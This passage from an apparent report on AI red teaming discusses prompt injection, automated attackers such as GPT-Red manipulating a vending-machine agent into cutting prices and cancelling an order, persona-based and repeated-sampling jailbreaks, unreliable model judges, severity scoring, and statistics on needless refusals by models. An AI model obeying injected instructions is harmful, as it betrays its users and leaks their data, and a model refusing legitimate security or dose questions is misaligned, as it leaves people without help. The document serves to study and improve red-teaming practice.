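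The results on speed are even less certain. Mulla and colleagues report that people were typically 5.2 times as fast as automated attacks when they succeeded, but the median times of 1.5 and 11.6 minutes imply a factor of nearly eight. The gap may also partly reflect which puzzles people chose to automate, since, as the paper acknowledges, they are unlikely to write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes.

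Some of these problems also affect a comparison that OpenAI published in July 2026. The comparison concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them instead of its user's. For example, if the pharmacy's chatbot read suppliers' web pages, text planted on a page might make it send out customers' records.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 participants submitted 67,634 attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. OpenAI recreated the contest's scenarios and gave them to GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attacks from the contest.

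OpenAI built both the attacker and the target, and ran the comparison itself. GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, although in different scenarios, while the organisers hid the names of the target models from the contestants. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and much better when it could test attacks on the target and revise them.

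It is also unclear what OpenAI's 13% figure for humans measures. It may be the share of submissions that succeeded, since the whole contest had 8,648 successes in 67,634 submissions, which is also 13%. The match may be a coincidence, because the contest covered 13 models and OpenAI's test only one. But if the figure is a rate per submission, it describes an average human attack, while GPT-Red's describes the final attack it chose after a search. The 464 contestants together could then have succeeded in more than 13% of scenarios.

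Even with these reservations, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a specially trained attacker can beat typical contestants when the goal is clear and success is easy to check. But few organisations could train one. Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much computing power for GPT-Red as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Dreadnode's agent is closer to what a pharmacy chain could afford, but nobody has formally compared it with expert humans. Its co-creator Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, manipulation that depends on context, and attacking new kinds of system with little history of attacks.

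### New methods and new harms

Automated attackers can now do more than repeat known attacks. GPT-Red found a type of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning, which was new to its developers, although another group discovered it at about the same time. OpenAI's staff also gave GPT-Red three goals in a test on a vending machine business run by an AI agent in their office, and it achieved all of them. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order another expensive item and offer it at the same price, and cancelled a customer's order.

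Finding a new way to reach a goal is different from noticing a harm that should have been a goal. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives an example of such a harm. While testing GPT-4o's speech feature, red teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A program could easily have checked for this by comparing the two voices, but the developers first had to realise that it might happen. Wallace and colleagues accept that humans may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

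Developers still pay for human attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further rounds of the prompt injection contest, the latest in August 2026, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the partners. Several AI companies are also sponsoring a three-week competition with large prizes. This suggests that developers don't yet consider automated attacks sufficient, but it doesn't prove that people find things programs miss, since companies may have other reasons to sponsor a contest.

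*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* lists three human contributions that Microsoft's team considers essential: subject expertise, cultural competence and emotional intelligence. Subject expertise matters partly because model judges are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine.

The evidence on culture is mixed. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' refusals and resistance to attacks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, even though the final stage of training used only English. Automatically translating English attacks may therefore be a reasonable first test for languages with this much written material. The team left open whether the result holds for languages with less text. Translation also can't add a local prejudice that was missing from the English attacks, such as the Korean one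 about regional universities.

Emotional intelligence mattered when the team tested how a chatbot responds to people in distress, including those who have lost a loved one or talk about harming themselves. Microsoft has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. The paper maintains that only humans can assess the full range of interactions people might have with AI systems. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners, who did not test it against an automated alternative. A program could play a grieving user in thousands of conversations of different lengths, which would exhaust a human tester, but people would still need to decide which replies might hurt someone.

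### Giving the attacker a personality

One way to combine the two approaches is to have a program attack in the manner of a particular person. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, built such a system in *PersonaTeaming*. They added personas, which are short descriptions of imagined people, to RainbowPlus, an existing program that rewrites harmful requests by combining a type of risk with a style of attack. Some personas were experts in manipulation, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor.

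The system can use a fixed persona or generate new ones. To generate one, a model invents a persona to suit the request, and a judge scores how well the new and current personas fit that request. The system keeps the higher-scoring persona and breaks ties in favor of the new one, which encourages variety.

The researchers used up to 150 starting requests and tested six older models from the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2.5 families. GPT-4o both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The averages across the six models were as follows, with the political strategist's success rate calculated from the reported increase of 37%:

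| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 21.0% | 0.553 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Newly generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Newly generated users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate, and generated personas also made the prompts more varied. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive helps an attack succeed, while details of age, work and family mainly add variety. But the diversity score measures only how few words the prompts share. A request for the same harmful information in a yoga instructor's vocabulary would count as variety even if it exposed the same fault.

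The task was also odd for ordinary-user personas, because the system gave them harmful requests to start from. Its stay-at-home mother, for instance, asked how to argue for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. This persona was still acting as an attacker, so its results provide little evidence about what happens when a real mother asks an honest question.

Deng and colleagues then let 11 practitioners write their own personas and edit the resulting attacks. One participant described a product designer, and the system produced a request for a speech against the needs of disabled people. The idea surprised the participant and worked on the target. Others didn't follow the system's suggestions but found them useful when they had run out of ideas.

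Participants who made more edits to the generated prompts had more successful attacks (correlation 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.94). Those who wrote more personas had fewer. This suggests that revising prompts helps more than adding personas, but 11 participants are too few to be sure, and more edits also meant more attempts. The study also can't show how much the personas helped, because everyone used them last, for about 30 minutes, after two ten-minute sessions with other methods.

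### Can simulated people replace stakeholders?

Two of the 11 participants saw PersonaTeaming as a cheap substitute when no human testers are available. But another participant noticed that most of its prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group, and the researchers found some of the generated personas stereotypical. This is a serious weakness in a test for bias, because the attacking model may have the same stereotype as the target and fail to flag a biased reply. Kim and colleagues' Korean participants, by contrast, used their own unease to decide what to ask next.

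Deng and colleagues advise people who write personas to describe circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, instead of supposed group traits. They also recommend checking who is missing from the set of personas and, when the stakes are high, involving someone from the community concerned. They want reports to include the personas that failed to produce harm, so that readers don't mistake the results for a ranking of dangerous identities.

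Simulated stakeholders may be more useful before testing begins. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, had a language model play stakeholders in a chatbot companion. Each stakeholder named others the system might affect, and the program connected them in a network in which they suggested risks. It gave priority to risks from stakeholders who linked otherwise separate groups. On a five-point scale, the risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single model, and they were no less plausible or severe.

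The researchers then gave 11 teams of young chatbot users from non-Western countries, 40 people in all, a list of risks to start from. Some teams got the simulated stakeholders' list, and the others got a list written by 45 AI practitioners. Teams with the simulated list identified more risks, especially systemic ones and ones involving how people interact with AI. This evidence is promising but limited, since there were only 11 teams. The study also compared simulated stakeholders with practitioners, so it doesn't show that simulated stakeholders can match the people who would be harmed. Zhou and colleagues present the tool as preparation for consulting affected communities.

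For the pharmacy, such a program might suggest neighbours who collect other people's medicines, a group the staff had forgotten. The chain could then invite some real neighbours to test the chatbot. Only real people can say whether a reply embarrassed them in front of a friend, and a simulated neighbour has no standing to accept a risk on anyone's behalf. Its approval would be output from the chain's own software, which the chain could not accurately report as community consent.

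### Automation that supports testers

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge automation by what it does for testers as well as by the time it saves. They propose three aims: proficiency (testers' skill), agency (their ability to shape the work) and adaptability (the ability to respond to new risks and particular settings).

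Zhang and colleagues base their argument on a comparison with content moderation. Social media companies automated part of that work to review more posts at lower cost. The researchers suggest that this may have led companies to demand faster work from human moderators without giving them more support. Automated filters also wrongly flagged harmless posts, including some on LGBTQ+ subjects, which could leave moderators with more to check. A red team that receives hundreds of automated findings could face the same problem.

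Zhang and colleagues suggest building proficiency with training material that introduces new testers to disturbing content gradually, and with tools that produce variations on an expert's prompt. For example, if a pharmacist found that the chatbot stopped taking warfarin into account after three messages, a program could try the same conversation with other medicines and other delays. The pharmacist would then examine the pattern instead of typing every version. They also suggest protecting agency with tools that make distressing images less realistic but still let testers recognise the problem.

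Zhang and colleagues wrote that methods designed for scale rely on broad, predefined attack strategies. GPT-Red changes its approach to suit each target, so the case for human testers' adaptability needs some revision. Zhang and colleagues' point about social context is stronger, because an automated attacker can adapt very well to a model's defences and still lack information about which questions are harmless in one town but would shame someone in another.

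The paper is a commentary and doesn't test whether tools designed on these principles produce better red teaming. A developer three weeks from launch could reasonably object that it needs faults found, whoever finds them. For its next product, though, it will also need people who can recognise a new kind of fault, and testers who only approve a program's findings may get little practice at this. An organisation could check by occasionally having its testers work without the program and recording whether they still find faults that it missed.

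## Judging whether an attack succeeded and how serious it is

If the attack success rate for the pharmacy's chatbot falls from 9% to 6% after a repair, the chain can conclude that the chatbot has become safer only when both figures accurately measure the same thing.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that comparisons of attack success rates often set figures side by side that measure different things. They use the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the usual one. Doctors care about these figures because they are estimates of how future patients will fare. If the researchers had counted two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one, the comparison would be invalid however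 many patients they studied.

In their framework, an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability of success. That probability has a definite value only once the red team has specified:

- **the success criteria**, which define what counts as a failure of the target system;
- **the distribution of goals**, meaning the harmful things attackers want and how common each one is;
- **the conditions**, such as the attacker's access, knowledge and resources.

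For the pharmacy, the criterion might be that a reply names a dose for a baby. The goals might be the mix of medicines that parents ask about, and the conditions might be an ordinary customer account with the filter switched on. The red team can only estimate the resulting probability of success, because its test prompts don't cover every goal an attacker might have and its judge can misapply the criteria.

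Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The probability of surviving two years and the probability of surviving three, for example, do not meet it. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. Accuracy alone is not enough, because if a red team defined failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply that definition perfectly and the rate would still not measure safety.

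Repeating the same procedure doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. If a developer trains the next version of a model on the test prompts, the test no longer measures what it did. Conversely, a developer in Canada may need different prompts and judges in English and French to apply a single definition of toxic speech. The framework matters less when a red team only wants examples of failures.

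### One attempt or fifty

Suppose each attempt to get a baby's dose from the chatbot has a 2% chance of success. A team that makes one attempt per goal will report a rate of about 2%. If another team testing the same chatbot makes 50 independent attempts per goal, and counts the goal as reached when at least one works, its expected rate is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, published attack success rates usually count goals, not attacks, so a team can raise its rate by allowing more attempts.

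They found this problem in a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported an 89% success rate for its new method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival. The new method varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words, drew 392 replies to each prompt, and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one. The rival method got only one reply per prompt. With 392 tries, even a prompt that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in about 98% of cases.

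To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of extra tries, Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and drew 49 replies under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% under all but the most random settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 rose as the settings became more random. Randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which made them more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

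The average success rate per attempt doesn't determine how many goals a persistent attacker can achieve. If every goal has a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries each one 50 times will achieve about 64% of them. If one goal in ten has a 20% chance and the others have none, the average is still 2%, but the same attacker will achieve only 10% of them.

In another experiment, the team sent 160 undisguised requests to a Llama 2 model. It sampled 50 replies to each with the randomness set very high, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had tried 17 attack methods on the same requests, with about 50 tries each. The best method reached 88% on this model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that researchers should call an elaborate attack effective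 only if it beats plain repetition. These models are several years old, but repeated tries also raise the chance of at least one success on newer models.

The pharmacy's threat model determines which count it needs. A customer asks once, but someone with a stolen password can keep trying.

Other conditions can change how models rank. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single messages and 73% when they could adapt over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate for single messages but the lowest of all the models, about 8%, over several turns. Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its attack success rate of 88%. A chain that used single-message results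 to choose a model for a conversational chatbot could easily pick the wrong one.

### Test prompts that are not harmful

A high success rate may also mean that the prompts were harmless. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were supposed to break the usage policies of AI companies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy.

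Many of these requests only asked whether the model could do something. For example, a tester might ask the pharmacy's chatbot "Can you help with doses for babies?" and it might reply that it can answer questions about children's medicines. The reply gives no dose, so a judge that counts it as a success will inflate the attack success rate.

Differences between categories are also hard to interpret, because the prompts in one category may be easier for the chatbot to handle safely. If the chatbot fails more often on privacy than on drug combinations, the pharmacy may have a privacy problem, or its testers may have written cleverer questions about privacy.

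### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Suppose 5% of attacks on the chatbot succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successful attacks but wrongly flags 5% of failed ones. Out of 400 attacks, 20 succeed, and the judge catches 18 of them. It also flags 19 of the 380 failed attacks. The measured success rate is therefore 37 out of 400, or 9.25%, which is nearly twice the true rate. More than half of the flagged transcripts are false alarms.

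In general, if *a* is the true success rate, *c* is the share of successes that the judge catches and *f* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = *c* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

If 5% of attacks succeed, and a judge correctly flags 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 5% of the failures, the measured success rate is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925, or 9.25%. False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If a fix halves the true rate to 2.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 7.1%.

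A team that knows both error rates can recover the true success rate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing the result by *c* − *f*. In this example, (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives 5%. The correction is sensitive to errors in those rates. If the team estimates *f* at 3% instead of 5%, it will get about 7.2%.

A judge's errors distort comparisons more when they differ between systems. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from both. Yet the measured success rate averages 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge correctly identifies 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failed attacks on the first system, but identifies 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second. A comparison can therefore be unfair even when the judge's overall accuracy is the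 same for both systems.

The choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that scored the same attack with two judges. The attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a judge that followed fixed rules, but 64% and 36% with a judge based on ChatGPT.

Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse. Suppose a chatbot never fails, but the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each reply. With 50 attempts per goal, the judge will report a successful attack on about 92% of goals.

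### Model judges compared with human judges

Researchers who use a model as a judge often check some of its verdicts against people's. The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the two agree, but this can be high by chance. If a person and a model each label 90% of replies harmless at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example, agreement on 90% of replies would give a kappa of only 0.44.

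Published checks have produced very different results. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared a Gemini judge with PhD students with safety expertise. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o with people on replies to prompts in ten languages. *MultiBreak* (2026) examined two judges across five target models, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) four judges on replies to several kinds of attack.

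| Check | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Your Agent May Misevolve* | 25 cases for each of two models | Kappa of 0.72 and 0.82 |
| *Your Agent May Misevolve*, another experiment | 40 cases for each model | At most two disagreements per model |
| *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation* | 300 replies | People marked 136 unsafe, GPT-4o 150 |
| *MultiBreak* | A sample of conversations with five models | Especially low agreement between people and GPT-4.1 mini on two of the models |
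| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Human labels for 6,642 replies | Judges only slightly better on average than a coin flip |

The reassuring results come from small checks that researchers ran on their own judges. With 25 cases split evenly between safe and unsafe, changing one verdict moves kappa by about 0.08, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.82 could come from one case. The totals of 136 and 150 are even less informative, because people and GPT-4o could have disagreed about anywhere from 14 to 286 replies, depending on which ones each marked.

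For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated replies from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. Another AI judge had already flagged all 6,642 replies as harmful, but by the paper's counts people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. Using only flagged replies removed most of the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right, so the four judges would probably do better on a complete set of transcripts than they did here. But an attack success rate counts flagged replies, so a judge that can't tell which of them are harmful is still a serious problem.

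The same study found that much of the apparent success of some attacks came from the judge's mistakes. One attack generates up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful, which gives the judge thousands of chances to be wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each harm before counting it, and adjusting the success rate for the share of flagged replies that people confirm. The study used fairly small target models and judges from 2024. Newer judges may be more reliable, but a team would have to check this on its own transcripts.

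Using several judges helps reveal uncertainty in their verdicts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that the verdicts of different model judges correlated only moderately, and therefore reports results under more than one. In *MultiBreak*, two newer judges produced success rates about 30% apart for the same two models. Agreement between judges may also depend on the language. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation*, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked similar numbers of English replies as safe (305 and 307), but differed more on Swahili replies (88 and 111). Judges that agree may still share a mistake, such as treating a confident but wrong dose as good advice.

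The pharmacy chain could have its pharmacists assess a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the judge model's verdicts. The sample should include transcripts the judge model did not flag, because the flagged ones alone cannot show how many failures it missed. As Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, the chain should report the judge model's errors separately for each target system and type of attack.

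### When people disagree

Human judges are not always a fixed standard either. In NIST's ARIA pilot, annotators could not decide in 15% of the cases they considered whether an application had broken its guardrail. The most detailed attempt to handle such difficulties in red teaming is *STAR*, from Google DeepMind and Google. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 English conversations for it with a proprietary model.

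The program that wrote the testers' instructions could specify which rule to break, which group to target, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and whether to stick to one topic. It combined these at random, so the researchers could later compare results across groups. They found signs that the model produced more stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, a pattern that was not visible when race and gender were analysed separately.

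*STAR* also matched raters to the subject. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and people from a targeted group judged attacks on that group. For comparison, raters from outside the group judged some of the same kinds of attack. Group members found that the model had broken the rule on hate speech in 50% of ratings, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper gives two combined rates for outsiders, 30% in its text and 39% in a table, so the separate figures are safer to use.

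Members objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often passed a reply because it included a refusal or disclaimer. However, members were not significantly better at carrying out attacks on their own group. One of Kim and colleagues' Korean participants thought that outsiders can't ask the deeper questions. This result is some evidence against that view, although the task and the stereotypes were different.

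The higher rate among members doesn't prove that they were more accurate, because there was no independent standard of what counts as hateful. *STAR* instead argues for giving their ratings priority because members have relevant experience and are the people the hate speech targets. That is a good reason in a test for insults, but a weaker one in a test of whether a dose is correct, which a pharmacist can settle without belonging to any particular group.

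Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both explanations before adding a rating, and the researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators often identified what the disagreement was about, such as whether a fictional story can promote hatred, and generally did not just take a side. Agreement was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. This measure resembles kappa but can handle graded scales and more than two raters.

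#### Removing errors and keeping information

If raters disagree because one of them misread the rule, overlooked a message or got a fact wrong, that rater should correct the mistake. For example, a pharmacist should change her rating if she passed a reply about ibuprofen because she missed the customer's mention of warfarin.

Disagreement between raters is worth keeping if both have understood the conversation and the rule but differ over whether the reply harms people. When a chatbot asks whether someone helps her with her medicines, one customer may find the question considerate, while another may take it to imply that she is too old to manage. Averaging their ratings would make the reply look mildly acceptable, which is not how either of them judged it.

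Written reasons help distinguish the two cases. They also expose rules that are too vague. For example, two pharmacists may disagree about whether a general warning to ask a pharmacist is sufficient for a customer on warfarin. The chain should then decide its policy and have them judge again. If they still disagree once the rule is clear, the disagreement is probably about more than the wording.

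Organisers should not assume that a rater's demographic group explains the rating. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a dataset on chatbot safety with 123 ratings of each item. Raters agreed little (alpha = 0.24), and their demographics did little to predict the ratings, perhaps because judgements of harm are complex. Age was a much stronger predictor in a separate dataset on toxic comments. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people judge generated images, also looks at raters' reasoning and social context, which demographic labels can't capture.

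#### What a majority vote does

Most projects combine ratings by majority vote. Suppose that a fifth of a company's customers would find a model's reply humiliating. If three customers chosen at random rate the reply, a majority will flag it about 10% of the time. With 11 raters, that falls to about 1%. Adding raters reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it also makes the vote more likely to discard the minority's judgement.

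*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked for safety concerns that majority labels miss by modelling each demographic group's judgements as a set of readable rules. Most groups had rules that flagged items as unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. The paper proposes adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's. The added rules can only make an item count as less safe, so the combined policy would protect more people but also flag more replies that most people find harmless. A filter based on it could refuse more legitimate questions.

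A launch decision still requires a yes or no. The chain could decide in advance that a reply fails if most raters from the group it concerns object, even when most raters overall do not. It should also keep the individual ratings, so that anyone who disagrees with this policy can see how much it affected the result.

### Scoring how serious a failure is

An attack success rate counts a slightly rude reply and a reply that gives a fatal dose as one success each. Severity scoring tries to distinguish them by how much harm they could do. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a severity scoring scheme for cyberattacks developed by Scale, a company that sells red teaming to AI developers, businesses and public bodies.

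Scale's graders first score what the user asked for, which the scheme calls the request posture. They do this before reading the reply, because how harmful the reply is affects how malicious the request looks. They then score the capability uplift, meaning how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, by asking what the user would still have to supply. For example, a user who receives a working program only has to find a victim, while one who receives an explanation of the attack also has to write the program.

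The two scores together place a finding at P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). The more harmful the request, the less the model has to provide for the response to count as a failure. A working program that scans for weaknesses is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Graders score the whole conversation because several harmless-looking answers may add up to a working attack.

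The scheme is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict, but it depends partly on what users claim. Oathout and colleagues tell graders to ignore cover stories such as "I am a penetration tester". But an attacker can just as easily claim to own somebody else's code, and the same program would then count as a less serious finding.

The chain would also need changes before the pharmacy could use it. A mother who asks for her baby's dose is making an innocent request, but a wrong dose could kill the child. In a test for accidental harm, the chain should leave out the request posture and cover how bad the injury could be, how likely the customer is to follow the advice, and whether she could notice the mistake in time.

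Anthropic has drafted a different scheme, which rates jailbreaks, or ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating adds up scores for four qualities:

- how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many different tasks it works on;
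- how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

A technique that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now score 0 because ordinary scanning programs detect it. Assessors may raise the final level above the calculated one but may not lower it, which makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing finding. They still use judgement when setting the four scores.

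The two schemes can rate the same event differently because Scale scores a conversation and Anthropic scores a technique. Scale may rate a reply containing a working attack on a named victim as critical, while Anthropic may rate the technique behind it lower if it works only once and takes months to find. A report that describes a finding as "high" should therefore name the scheme. Severity will also influence which faults are repaired first.

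### Counting needless refusals

Scale treats over-refusal as a failure too, as NIST did in the ARIA pilot. Oathout and colleagues write four versions of each topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. They argue that refusal does particular harm in cybersecurity, because most people who ask for help are developers, students and defenders, and attackers can turn to a more permissive model. In Scale's test of six models on 1,849 prompts, the most permissive, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of the prompts. Every closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%. An AI model judged the answers, so these differences depend partly on how its errors varied across the six models.

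In March 2026, Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, reported that models had refused 12.2% of 2,390 real requests from people defending computer systems, and 43.8% of those about making a system harder to attack. Scale has a commercial interest in persuading developers to test for such refusals, but a chatbot that won't help someone secure a network has clearly failed that person.

Some refusals depend on superficial wording. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which three leading models refused a request but complied when the same action was requested with a different introduction. The paper proposes judging requests by their content, weighing the potential harm against the benefit to defenders, including how often legitimate users are likely to need the same thing.

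Other refusals are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its filters block to be more certain of stopping dangerous ones, and it widened this margin for Claude Fable 5 compared with earlier models. A red team can count these refusals as failures, but the developer may have knowingly accepted them. The report should then give the number of legitimate requests blocked, so that others can judge whether the extra protection is worth it.

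Developers and evaluators present the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones in different ways. The FORTRESS leaderboard from Scale Labs gives each model one score for harmful content and another for needless refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models balance the two. A single figure is easier to compare but can hide large differences. If one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 71% of harmless ones, and another scores 85% on both, a simple average gives each model 85%.

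Even separate rates can mislead if harmful requests are rare. Suppose the pharmacy's customers ask 200,000 dose questions a year, and one in a thousand would be dangerous to answer. A filter that blocks 90% of the dangerous questions and 5% of the others will stop 180 dangerous answers and refuse 9,990 legitimate questions, or about 55 for each dangerous answer stopped. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the 180 answers could have done and on what customers with legitimate questions do after a refusal. The chain therefore needs to score the severity of its refusals as well as its wrong answers.

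## Duties to testers and to outsiders

Someone has to read a reply to score how harmful it is, and a tester often has to imagine a person who would want it. At the pharmacy chain, a tester might spend an afternoon posing as a man who plans to poison his wife. The chain has duties to that tester and to people who take no part in the exercise, such as a customer whose prescriptions the tester extracts.

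### What the work can do to testers

The harms a company chooses to test for determine what its testers have to write and read, and their terms of employment affect whether they can object. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, point out that a company's own employees usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red teaming request. Outsourced workers have less protection, and outside experts may receive job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money. These observations are based on earlier research into similar work, not on a study of red teams.

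In their account, a tester may have to take on the persona of a harasser or trafficker, invent a plan for that person, and then judge how harmful the result is. They quote one tester's suggested motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Innocent personas can be hard too, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice.

Red teaming can cause testers distress through repeated exposure to disturbing material and through moral injury. According to the main American psychiatric manual, repeatedly seeing details of traumatic events at work can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories. Moral injury is guilt or shame about doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. For example, a tester who writes racist messages to provoke a racist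 reply may feel responsible for both the messages and the reply.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this active part of the job "interactional labor" and argue that it carries its own risks. Some of their evidence comes from distant comparisons, such as studies finding that veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans. A closer comparison is a virtual reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a simulated woman, although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. Knowing that a target is artificial therefore doesn't prevent distress, but the experiment doesn't show that the distress lasts.

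Direct evidence about testers is scarce. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. They found moral injury, intrusive thoughts and heightened alertness to danger in daily life. One interviewee had to study white supremacist blogs and bring the language back to the team. Being better at making a model produce harmful output could make people feel worse about themselves.

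Only nine of the 67 survey participants did red teaming, however, and five of those nine also did other content work, so the survey can't show which task caused their symptoms. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average. Pendse and colleagues also mention that testers in an early Anthropic exercise felt positive about their tasks. Some testers clearly suffer, but nobody knows what share do. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), some of whom led red teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that they knew of few if any studies of red teaming itself and that confidentiality agreements often conceal the practice.

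### How far the comparison with content moderation goes

Because of this gap, researchers borrow from studies of social media moderators. Moderators and testers deal with similar subjects, including violence, hate speech and child abuse. Many in both groups work on contract, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from talking about their work.

The comparison may underestimate the risk to testers, because moderators review harmful material and testers help to create it. It may also overestimate the risk, because a moderator may watch a recording of a real assault, while a tester often reads text that a model made up. The red teamers in the *AURA* survey also typically spent 15 hours a week on such content, whereas most participants spent 30 to 40.

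Estimates for moderators vary widely as well. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, cite another in which 53% reached a clinical level. Gauthier and colleagues then ran their own study, partly with clinical interviews, which are more reliable than questionnaires for making a diagnosis. They compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technical support workers:

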